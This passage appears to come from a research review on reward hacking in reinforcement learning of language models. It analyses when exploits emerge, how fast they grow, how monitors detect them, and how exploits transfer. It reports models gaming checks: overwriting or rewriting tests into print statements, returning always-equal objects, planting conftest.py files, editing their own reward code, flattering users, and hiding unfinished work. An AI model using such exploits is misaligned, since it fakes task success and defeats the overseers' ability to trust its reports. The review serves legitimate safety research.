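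When trained on easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never switched to exploits, but Llama still did. Llama was the weaker programmer, solving 6.8% of the test problems when trained on the harder problems without access to the tests, compared with 15.2% for Phi-4-mini. The easier problems were evidently still too hard for Llama to earn much reward honestly, so difficulty has to be measured relative to the model.

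The experimenters then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, trying limits of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of 256 rollouts per step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models turned to exploits. The problems were the same in all these runs, so neither their source nor their wording can explain the difference. This also suggests another way honest success holds exploits back. Each rewarded honest answer makes honest answers more common, and the limit removes much of that reinforcement.

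These results fit the work of Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, who saw the exploits appear reliably only after they moved their models to harder problems.

### A bonus on top of the task

Prime Intellect varied difficulty by changing only how it scored the rules in the prompt. The prompt and the hidden bonus for the word "silver" stayed the same, so the model should have been equally likely to write "silver" at the start of every run.

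| How the rules counted | Score on the rules during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer had to pass every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one rule was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

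The word took over soonest when the visible task was too hard for the model, somewhat later when the model had already mastered the task, and latest when the model could gradually improve at it. Prime Intellect describes this as competition between gradients, the directions in which each part of the reward pushes the model's parameters. While the model can still improve on the visible task, much of the difference in reward between rollouts comes from that task. When the task is too hard or already mastered, most of the difference comes from the bonus.

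GRPO can make this effect strong because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in a group of eight contains "silver" and all eight get the same score on the rules. The bonus is then the only difference between the rewards, and the "silver" answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, whether the bonus is worth half a point or a hundredth. If the scores on the rules also vary, with a standard deviation as large as the bonus, the word adds only about 0.8 to the answer's advantage on average. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that take many steps and rarely succeed. When every rollout in a group fails, a tiny additional reward can supply all the variation, and the division then gives it as much effect as a large one. Prime Intellect says only that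 it compares each rollout with its group's average, so its runs may not have had this amplification.

The last two rows of the table don't fit the explanation well. The model's score improved more when all the rules counted than when seven did (by 0.28 against 0.18), so the visible task should have competed harder and delayed the word for longer, but the word took over 19 steps sooner. Some of the gaps may also be noise. In the prompt experiment described in the previous section, the run with no extra instruction appears to have used the same settings as the run that averaged all the rules, yet the word needed 64 steps to take over instead of 58. Given that difference, the gap between 47 and 51 is meaningless and the gap between 51 and 58 is doubtful. The gap between 38 and 77 is harder to attribute to chance.

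### A rule that should have blocked the exploit

Prime Intellect also added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", so a response containing "silver" could not satisfy every rule. The exploit became established more readily with this rule than without it. According to Prime Intellect, many common words contain a "v", so the rule limited how well the model could do on the visible task. Once its score on that task stopped improving, the bonus was the main way left to earn more reward.

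The rule was also a weak deterrent because breaking it lowered the score so little. The example prompt in the post has nine rules. If the new rule was the tenth and the score averaged all ten, breaking it would remove a tenth of the visible score. Writing "silver" would still increase the total reward as long as the bonus made up more than about 9% of that total. An answer that contained "have" or "every" had already broken the rule, so adding "silver" did not lower its score further.

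A developer who patches a loophole by adding a check to an averaged reward could run into both problems. Setting the whole reward to zero when the check fails would at least stop the exploit from earning reward, but it could also make the task much harder.

### Why a solved task protects one grader and not the other

The two studies had similar results on hard tasks but different results on easy ones. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, no exploit took hold on problems that the model usually solved. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the word took over faster on tasks that the model had already mastered than on tasks where it could still improve.

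The difference comes from how the rewards work. Lyu and colleagues' judge either accepts or rejects an answer, and an accepted exploit earns exactly what a correct answer earns, so it has no advantage in a group of correct answers. Prime Intellect's bonus is added to the task reward, so an answer that follows the rules and contains "silver" scores higher than one that only follows the rules. If all eight answers follow the rules and only one contains the word, that answer still gets an advantage of about 2.5.

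When the reward is a single pass/fail score, mastering the task therefore protects against exploits, and the protection grows during training. *PAPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards of 1 and 0 and found that the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. However, some of those rollouts came from groups in which every answer failed, where a single accepted exploit would get the maximum advantage.

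When the reward is a sum of several scores, a model that masters one part can still exploit the others. The biography environment that Wong and colleagues built uses this kind of reward, which helps explain why their model kept inventing details. Many developers combine scores for correctness, format and style, so neither experiment is obviously closer to real training.

### Difficulty also changes what the model tries

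Hard tasks may also raise the model's propensity to exploit, which has been treated as fixed so far. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five finished models, without further training, on the word game Wordle and two puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle. Each game had planted loopholes and five difficulty levels. Harder levels allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, for example, and added disks in Tower of Hanoi. For most models and games, the exploit rate rose with each level, though each model played each game only ten times per level.

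In reinforcement learning, this would add to the effect of scarce honest reward, because the model would produce more exploits on the problems where each one is reinforced most strongly. This added effect probably wasn't important in the study by Lyu and colleagues. Their model wrote some worthless patterns often enough on easy problems to earn several rewards per step, but didn't come to rely on them.

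The difficulty of the exploit also matters. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model exploits a grader when the loophole is easier to find than the real solution. Their evidence is the experiment with disguised answers described earlier, which varied the difficulty of the loophole but not of the task, so it doesn't test the effect of task difficulty.

### When the intended behaviour is harder to find

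In some environments, the exploit is easy to reach, while the intended behaviour takes a long series of correct moves. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. Some of the puzzles have an observed reward, which training optimises, and a different hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. The prompt shows the grid and the possible moves but doesn't state a goal.

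In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn this reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow, and all four model sizes learned to do that. The 7B and 14B models reached an observed reward of about +22 and a hidden reward near zero, compared with about +50 for completing laps. Before training, both rewards were well below zero and fairly close together, so training raised the hidden reward too, but by much less.

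Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid heads for the nearest reward, so the four rollouts in each group all use similar tricks. If none of them completes a lap, training can't reinforce laps. The exploration bottleneck that can keep models from learning exploits here kept them from learning the honest behaviour.

They tried several remedies, mostly without effect:

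- A prompt that encouraged the model to explore delayed the exploit in another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two made no difference.
- A training method that compares individual moves instead of whole attempts led to the same behaviour.
- An entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable token choices, did nothing useful at a weight of 0.01. At 0.1 the model's output became incoherent.

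The entropy bonus probably failed because it randomizes single tokens, while a lap requires the model to stick to an unusual plan for many moves.

Better exploration might not have helped much. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the puzzle, earned an observed reward of only 24, compared with 22 for the back-and-forth trick. Even if a model had tried both, training would have favored laps only slightly. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, and the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The shortcut earns more observed reward when there is no supervisor, so more exploration could even help a model find it. The 14B runs on both puzzles also stopped before training had converged.

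A third puzzle, Island Navigation, has no separate hidden reward. The agent loses a point for every move until it reaches the goal, and walking into the water ends the attempt. The smaller models rarely found the goal, so attempts that ended quickly in the water lost the fewest points and scored best in their groups, and these models learned to walk into the water. One run of the 14B model learned to reach the goal instead, but the result didn't hold across its three random seeds.

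## Why do exploit rates stay flat and then jump?

An exploit rate can stay near zero for dozens of steps and then pass 50% within about twenty more, even though the grader and the training setup haven't changed. A model that rarely writes an exploit is rarely rewarded for it, so training strengthens the exploit slowly at first. As the model writes it more often, it earns more reward, and the rate grows faster. In the Qwen3-4B runs, a typical case, exploits overtook correct answers at steps 80 to 100.

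### A model with two choices

Suppose a model does one of two things on every problem. With probability p it exploits the grader and earns 1, and otherwise it makes an honest attempt that fails and earns 0. A single parameter θ, called a logit, sets the probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, and a logit of −4.6 to 1%. Plain policy gradient, the older method on which GRPO builds, changes θ in proportion to how steeply the average reward rises with θ. The average reward here is simply p, which rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p). Each step therefore adds c × p(1 − p) to θ, where c combines the learning rate and the size of the reward. Multiplying by the same rate again gives the change in p:

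change in p per step = c × p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, this is roughly c × p². One factor of p arises because a rarer exploit appears in fewer rollouts and so earns fewer rewards. The other arises because the same change in the logit moves a small probability less. Adding 0.1 to the logit raises a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 1% by only 0.1 points.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same expression with c = 2 in a study of why reinforcement learning stalls on plateaus. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for any number of choices, the logit of each choice moves in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. GRPO gives a lone success in a group a large advantage, which increases c. But groups that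 contain a rare exploit are still rare, so both factors of p remain.

With c = 2 and small p, 1/p falls by 2 at every step. If the exploit starts at 1%, 1/p starts at 100.

| Step | 0 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 50% |

The rate rises from 1% to 5% in 40 steps and from 5% to 50% in only nine more. If the exploit starts at 0.5% instead, 1/p starts at 200 and the rate reaches 50% at step 99 rather than step 49, so halving the starting rate roughly doubles the wait.

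The approximation fails at high p, where it predicts a rate above 100% before step 50. Under the full equation, which includes the (1 − p)² term, the exploit rate reaches 5% at step 42, 50% at step 54 and 90% at step 61. Starting from 0.5%, it takes until step 105 to reach 50%, a little less than twice as long.

### Growth at a constant rate

A common alternative is logistic growth, in which the change in p per step is k × p(1 − p) for some constant k. Each step then multiplies the odds of an exploit by the same number, and the wait until p reaches one half is

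ln((1 − p₀) / p₀) / k

where p₀ is the starting rate. The wait depends only on the logarithm of the starting rate, so halving it adds about 0.7/k steps however rare the exploit is. With k = 0.1, an exploit that starts at 1% takes 46 steps to reach one half, and one that starts at 0.5% takes 53.

Growth would follow this curve if each step moved the logit by the same amount, regardless of how often the exploit had appeared. Adam, the optimizer used in most language-model training, brings updates closer to this. It divides each parameter's update by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradients, so a small but consistent gradient can still cause a sizeable change. The rescaling is only partial because the same parameters also receive gradients from everything else the model is learning.

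Supervised fine-tuning removes one of the two factors of p. Schaul and colleagues point out that supervised training data contain the right answer however rarely the model would produce it, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own data. This helps explain why about 190 bad examples in *Countdown-Code* were enough to make exploits more frequent in models that had never learned them on their own.

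### Neither model fits the timings

Prime Intellect's secret words started at different rates, so they provide a rough test of the two models. In the table, each model's speed is set to match the word "Midnight", which took 18 steps to reach half of the stories, and the model then predicts the other words. The p² column uses the full equation.

| Secret word, from commonest to rarest | Logistic prediction | p² prediction | Observed steps |
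|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Ocean | 23 | 56 | 44 |
| Copper | 25 | 84 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 28 | 161 | just over 100 |

The logistic model's predicted time is right for the most common word but far too short for the rarest. The p² model's predicted time is too short for the most common word and too long for the others. For the three rarest words, the observed time lies between the two predictions.

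The starting rates of the rare words are uncertain, because each seems to rest on at most three appearances. If "Tuesday" really started at 0.25% instead of 0.16%, the p² model would predict about 104 steps, close to the observed time. No plausible starting rate makes the logistic model fit "Tuesday", since it would predict only 44 steps even at 0.004%, the lowest rate the sample allows. The words also differ in how easily they fit into a story about a forest, so a single value of c or k may not suit them all.

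Lyu and colleagues found that the onset step is close to one over exposure, which also falls between the predictions of the p² and logistic models. They define onset as a rise of five percentage points. Raising the starting rate from 1% to 4% would shorten the wait for onset by a factor of five or six under the p² model and about two under the logistic model, while their fitted curve implies a factor of four. This comparison is loose because exposure depends on the judge's false-positive rate as well as the starting rate.

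The p² model explains why the number of rewards before onset varied much less than the time it took to collect them. Each rewarded exploit moves the logit by about the same amount, and the distance the logit has to cover depends only on the logarithm of the starting rate. An exploit that starts out ten times rarer therefore needs only a few more rewards, but the rewards arrive about ten times more slowly.

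A single curve measured finely enough could distinguish the two models, because their predictions differ most midway through the flat period. For an exploit that starts at a rate of 0.09%, as Qwen3-4B's test overwrite did, and reaches 50% at step 90, the logistic model predicts a rate of about 3% at step 45, or seven or eight exploits in a batch of 256. The p² model predicts 0.18%, or about one exploit every two steps. Qwen3-4B had no apparent exploits for several dozen steps, which fits the p² model better, though a handful of exploits per batch is easy to miss on a plot.

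### More than two behaviours

Real models have more than two options, and the others can delay an exploit. Mei and colleagues studied a system with three choices that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the model starts by picking the worst choice 94% of the time. When the best choice starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, policy gradient quickly settles on the best. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) reports that when the best starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, policy gradient needs over 7,000 iterations to escape from the wrong choice.

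At the first step, the average reward is about 0.15, so the best choice's logit moves in proportion to 0.01 × 0.85, or 0.0085, and the second-best's in proportion to 0.05 × 0.75, or 0.038. The second-best choice's logit grows over four times as fast, and that choice takes over. The average reward then rises to almost 0.9, which leaves the best choice with an advantage of only 0.1 and a very small probability. An exploit that earns slightly more reward than something the model already does well could be stuck in the same way for much longer than its starting rate suggests. These calculations use exact averages, but in a real run the model might not sample the best choice at all during that time.

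Schaul and colleagues examined a different obstacle, which arises when one system learns two tasks with shared parameters and improving at one makes it worse at the other. If p₁ and p₂ are its chances of success on the two tasks, then

change in p₁ = 2p₁²(1 − p₁)² − p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)

The first term is the growth from the two-choice model. When p₁ is 1% and p₂ is 30%, the subtracted term is about ten times larger, so p₁ shrinks while the system learns the other task. p₁ can recover once p₂ is close to 100% and the subtracted term vanishes. If an exploit and honest problem-solving conflicted like this, the exploit would become less frequent while the model was still improving at the task. This is one possible explanation for Prime Intellect's finding that the word took over latest on tasks where the model could still improve.

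In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of varying ability on flawed rewards, in simulations such as traffic control. Past some level of ability, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward fell sharply. These jumps are between separately trained agents, such as a smaller and a larger model, rather than between steps of one run. The two kinds of jump may be related. In the example above, a run of 54 steps ends with 50% exploits if the model starts at 1%, but only about 1.1% if it starts at 0.5%. A small difference in starting rate between two models can therefore look like a sharp threshold if both get the same amount of training.

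### Prime Intellect's three phases

Prime Intellect divides its takeovers into three phases. In the baseline phase, the word "silver" almost never appears. In the ramp, it goes from near zero to about half of the answers over roughly 20 steps. In liftoff, it stays above half and becomes nearly universal. In the experiments on task difficulty, the word took over at steps ranging from 38 to 77, so if the ramp always took about 20 steps, most of the variation was in the length of the baseline phase. Both growth models predict this, because an exploit's starting rate no longer affects its growth once it reaches 5%.

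Prime Intellect also measured the variance of the hidden reward within each group of rollouts. In every run where the word took over, the variance peaked within two steps of liftoff, when between 34% and 58% of answers contained the word. The post describes this peak as the moment of strongest gradient signal, but it had to fall near liftoff because the post defines liftoff as the point where the word passes 50%. If p is the share of answers containing the word, the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is p(1 − p), which is always largest at 50%.

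For the same reason, the variance can't give much warning. When the exploit rate is 1%, the variance is 0.0099, which is almost the same number.

### How soon a judge's bias takes hold, and how fast

When a judge scores open-ended answers against a list of criteria (a rubric), a model can exploit the judge's preferences to get a higher score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences one at a time. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who leaked answers into prompts.) They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second judge added half a point if the answer contained the planted feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed output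 format.

Six of the eight combinations of feature and task led to a takeover. Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the step at which two smoothed signals had both passed their thresholds. The signals were the gap between the total and rubric scores and the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent onset step.

They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any takeover. It divides the odds that a feature appears in a good answer by the odds that it appears in a bad one, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

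| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, features with higher odds ratios took hold sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that often appears in good answers gets reinforced along with them. The same thing happened in the `run_tests()` environment, where rewarding correct answers that also redefined the test function reinforced the redefining. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how rare a feature is. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity is why two features never took over, namely blessing phrases on the instruction tasks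 and the fixed format on the health questions.

After onset, most features' share of the answers appears to have risen by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format on the instruction tasks, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, because when they explicitly asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format correctly only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the others. In the simple model, difficulty can't fully explain the slower growth, because an exploit that fails a third of the time should grow about two-thirds as fast, and this one grew less than a fifth as fast.

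This slow growth took about 140 steps whether Wang and colleagues set the bonus to 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. In the two-choice model, growth is proportional to the difference in reward, so tripling the bonus should have cut the time to about a third. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes some of the effect of the bonus's size, and the difficulty of writing the format may have limited the rest. The format curve rises gradually, so not every exploit that takes hold does so with a jump.

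### When one exploit replaces another

The first exploit to take over doesn't always last. In four runs by Lyu and colleagues, the model had learned two worthless patterns beforehand. In three of those runs, the second pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46 rewarded exploits per step, too low for it to take hold first.

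The replacement was always a pattern that the judge accepted more often than the winner. For example, suppose the winner earns reward 61% of the time and the replacement 90%. Once the winner fills most groups, the average acceptance rate is about 61%, so another copy of the winner has no advantage on average. A copy of the replacement has an average advantage of about 0.6, so it can become more common while the winner becomes less common.

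The model can switch to the other pattern only if it still writes that pattern occasionally. In the fourth run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the model's answers, so the first pattern stayed dominant. The first takeover therefore affects which exploits the model can still discover, because it crowds out the rare ones.

### Exploits that fall and come back

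*From Rebound to Remedy* found that the exploit rate rose, fell and rose again in both of its small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with all five random seeds for each. The models could rewrite their tests, but the prompt didn't suggest doing so.

1. **Steps 0 to 10.** A large share of rollouts rewrote the test function from the very first step, but most of them earned little. The rewritten tests still checked the answer with assert statements, and the model's own solution failed them.
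2. **Steps 10 to 25.** The model rewrote the tests less often and tried to solve the problems, with little success on medium and hard ones.
3. **From about step 25.** The model went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with print statements, which can't fail. These exploits soon dominated.

The shape of the curve depends on what one counts. Attempts to tamper with the tests were common at step 0, while successful exploits stayed rare until about step 25. The two-choice model can't produce a fall in tampering, but a model with three behaviours can: honest attempts, test rewrites with real checks, and test rewrites with print statements. Rewrites with real checks mostly fail, so training doesn't favour them. Rewrites with print statements always succeed, so even a few early on could spread unnoticed until they became the most common behaviour.

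The paper instead proposes that solving problems in the middle phase improves the model's understanding of what an acceptable answer looks like, which makes its later exploits more effective. The curves, as the paper describes them, don't require this explanation. Counting print-only rewrites during the first 25 steps would help decide between the two accounts. If their share rose steadily through the middle phase, the simple growth model would be enough. The limit on honest rewards, described in the previous section, shortened the middle phase in both models, as either account would predict.

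In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that in several long runs the reward collapsed to near zero after the model had learned to exploit the grader. With further training, the model learned to exploit it again, more robustly. The clearest example was Olmo 32B on the easier of the Institute's two problem sets. The researchers have no explanation for the collapse and say it may only be a training malfunction.

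That case differs from the rebound in the small models, which turned to honest attempts when their first exploits failed. A reward near zero means that Olmo was neither exploiting the grader nor solving many problems. The Institute's reward also gave credit for laying out the reasoning in the required format, so if the reported figure is the total, the model had stopped doing that too. This would suggest that its output had broken down generally, rather than that it had changed strategy.

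### What changes before the jump

EleutherAI examined how a model reasons when it first begins to exploit graders. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on exploits from its djinn problems, saved copies during training, and tested them on kinds of exploit the model hadn't trained on. It searched the model's reasoning in every successful exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass".

| Training step of the saved copy | Exploits found | Share with no such word | Typical position of the first such word |
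|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 17% | 41% |

Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the grader wrongly accepted, and deliberate exploits came later. The figures for step 6 are based on only four exploits, but the change from step 15 to step 44 is large.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a similar change during reinforcement learning. Beigi, Jin and Huang trained seven open-weight models on programming problems with the three loopholes Anthropic had used (the always-equal object, the early exit and the `conftest.py` file). The prompt contained only the problem statement. Their detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

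At step 40, the model returned an object that always compares equal in one of its answers, and reasoned that this was a correct way to make the result match the target. At step 80, it was unsure whether such an object "truly counts". At step 140, it wrote that the object didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

Beigi and colleagues showed the same set of exploits to every saved copy of the model. The share the model defended as correct solutions fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%.

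They also asked each copy whether a given solution solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what would make the tests accept a wrong answer. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The model's scores passed a fixed threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting the test result, and step 103 for explaining an exploit. Sustained exploitation, which they define as a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began only at about step 164.

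Beigi and colleagues regard these abilities as a precursor that the model learns before it starts to exploit the grader. But an exploit rate below 25% still allows for some exploits, and at least one always-equal answer appeared by step 40, more than 60 steps before the model could reliably explain exploits. Rare exploits may have been earning reward throughout, so the understanding could be as much a result of that training as a cause of the later rise in exploitation. To test for a causal link, Beigi and colleagues removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities. The exploit rate dropped by 26 percentage points, so the patterns do play some part in exploitation. But removing them also made ordinary failures more common, and the test doesn't show how the model first found the exploits.

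### Forecasting the jump

Beigi and colleagues used the same questions to predict when exploits would take hold. Their score is the share of the fixed exploits on which the model does well on all three questions at once. It passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained exploitation. In general, a higher score meant a shorter wait:

| Score now | Sustained exploitation begins |
|---|---|
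| about 0.55 | within about 20 steps |
| about 0.35 | within about 40 steps |
| about 0.15 | after more than 60 steps |

The exploit rate also rises before the jump, so the score is useful only if it adds information beyond that rate. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 saved copies from before the onset by both measures. Copies with an exploit rate below 5% but a high score had an average rate of 37% twenty steps later. Copies that already exploited the tests 15–30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%.

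The evidence is limited because Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and all the copies come from training on the same three loopholes. Asking the questions also requires a collection of exploits to show the model. A developer with such a collection could instead measure how often the model writes each exploit and how often the grader accepts it, as Lyu and colleagues did before training.

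The score's predictions also depend on the loophole staying open. At step 180, when the exploit rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy to a grader that ran the complete tests. Exploits fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73, a level that would normally predict an imminent takeover. When they brought the flawed grader back after 80 steps, sustained exploitation returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

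They take the fast return as a sign that the model had kept its understanding of the loopholes. The p² growth model offers another explanation, because the exploit rate was still 3% when the flawed grader came back. If the rate had been about 0.4% at the start of training, the growth model would predict a return about seven times faster than the first rise, even if the model had kept no understanding of the loopholes. Measuring the rate at step 0 precisely would help to separate the two explanations.

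#### Estimating rates that are too low to measure

EleutherAI tried to measure exploit rates directly while they were still too low to sample. Its method, importance sampling, deliberately makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The group fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on exploits without any reasoning, and had it solve the same problems again with its reasoning written out. It then made the original model continue from the first few words of that reasoning and counted the exploits. Each exploit receives the weight

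probability that the original model would write those first words / probability that the donor would

Suppose the donor begins its reasoning with certain words one time in 10 and the original model one time in 100,000. The weight is then 0.0001, and if half of the continuations are exploits, this opening adds 0.005% to the estimated exploit rate.

In the first saved copy of the model, starting with five words of the donor's reasoning led to an exploit 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude and about 0.03% with no help. But the estimates of the unaided rate were badly wrong.

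| Training step | Estimated rate | Rate found by ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates are too low by a factor of 60 to 100,000 because the method misses the usual way the model arrives at exploits. The search for words like "cheat" showed that early exploits mostly follow ordinary reasoning, whereas the donor's openings steer the model towards deliberate exploitation. The later estimate of 140% is not a possible rate, which shows how noisy the weights are.

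An error of this size rules out using the method to show that a run is safe. At the estimated rate for step 1, a run of 76,800 rollouts would expect about 0.0002 exploits, and a developer might conclude that the model would never find one. At the sampled rate it would expect about 22. (The sampled rate is itself uncertain, because it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts.)

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the first few saved copies to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%, and the estimates ranked every kind that did above every kind that didn't. Openings from a donor in a different model family gave less accurate predictions, and openings written by Claude did no better than chance. But the test was easy. Most of the negatives among its 16 cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method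 mainly had to tell those models apart from one that had.

EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning for the whole experiment, partly because it was cheaper and gave smoother learning curves. The model learned from examples of exploits, so it didn't need to find them on its own. It is still unclear whether the trend would predict anything in reinforcement learning, where a run may or may not find the exploit by chance.

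#### Finding the onset in the training logs

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that looks for the onset after the fact. It reads the prompts, answers and total scores from a training run, but not the separate score for the planted feature. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the exploit might be, and narrows down the step at which the exploit began. In the six runs with a takeover, the better version of the agent missed the onset by 20 steps on average, mostly because it was 82 steps late on the slow-growing format.

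Simpler monitors that judged each step's answers in isolation missed three of the six takeovers. A single answer containing a blessing or a favourite word looks harmless, and the change is visible only when compared with answers from earlier in the run. The agent relies on the same comparison, so it can't detect a difference until the logs contain enough exploits, and it can't give much warning during the flat phase.

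## Does learning one exploit help a model find others?

Learning one exploit often makes a model more likely to try others, but mostly when the new loophole is easy to see. This could ease the exploration bottleneck. If learning one exploit made a one-in-a-million exploit a hundred times more common, the rarer exploit's chance of appearing at least once in a run of 51,200 rollouts would rise from about 5% to about 99%. Only the first exploit would have to be found by chance, and each one learned could make the next easier to find.

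### Two studies from 2024

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) argued early on that it matters a great deal whether simple exploits lead to serious ones, because models are unlikely to stumble on sophisticated exploits or copy them from human writing.

The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo and four sets of questions that rewarded bad answers, such as telling people what they already believed. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers per question, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. On four other sets with different flaws, exploits became 2.6 times as common on average, with increases ranging from 1 to 19 percentage points. The model also reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answer, which could help it exploit many graders. But every question was multiple choice with the exploit among the options, so the model never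 had to think of one.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained an Anthropic model on a sequence of increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without the earlier training never did in 100,000.

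The 0.14% rate is higher than the rate at which Qwen3-4B first overwrote its tests, which was enough for training to pick up. The untrained model had zero successes in 100,000 attempts, so its rate was probably below 3 in 100,000, and the earlier stages probably raised it at least 45-fold. An increase that large can make a run likely to find an exploit it would otherwise probably miss.

Later studies replaced this hand-built ladder with ordinary programming tasks and found much higher rates of transfer, though very uneven ones.

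### Learning from harmless exploits

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand short conversations in which an assistant exploits the scoring of a harmless task. Each prompt states how the answer will be scored. For example, a thank-you note might earn points for phrases like "grateful", and the assistant fills the note with them. The trained models exploited unfamiliar tasks more often, including more realistic ones. Because the examples supplied the exploits and the prompts revealed the weakness, the study shows that learning to exploit some tasks can lead a model to exploit others, but not that it helps a model discover a hidden flaw.

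*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer between very different exploits. Training a model only to flatter users raised its rate of exploiting code graders from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training it only on code graders raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%. However, the model already used both exploits before this training, so it would have found them by chance anyway.

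### Thirteen exploits learned and thirteen held back

EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, described earlier, tested transfer within programming. After training on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b did equally well on 13 other kinds when asked to look for exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20b still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, so the examples mainly made them more willing to use exploits. There were a few exceptions, such as "mock functionality replacement", which both models managed only after fine-tuning.

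Prompts in reinforcement learning don't normally ask for exploits, so a model like Qwen would have to find each kind separately. EleutherAI speculates that this is why its Qwen models were so slow to learn to exploit djinn's graders.

Qwen3-4B's true transfer rate during reinforcement learning may have been well below 5%, or transfer may have been concentrated in a few easy kinds of exploit. In a batch of 256 rollouts spread evenly over 26 kinds, each kind gets about ten. At a 25% transfer rate, each kind would produce two or three exploits per step. At 4%, each would produce one about every two and a half steps, which is still more often than Qwen3-4B initially overwrote its tests. So if Qwen had transferred at 4%, training should have had some exploits to reinforce.

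The two experiments also differ in how much the models had learned. The fine-tuned models trained on 371 examples ten times each, while a model in the early steps of reinforcement learning may have had only a handful of rewarded exploits. The slow runs also mostly used the 8B and 14B models, not the 32B one.

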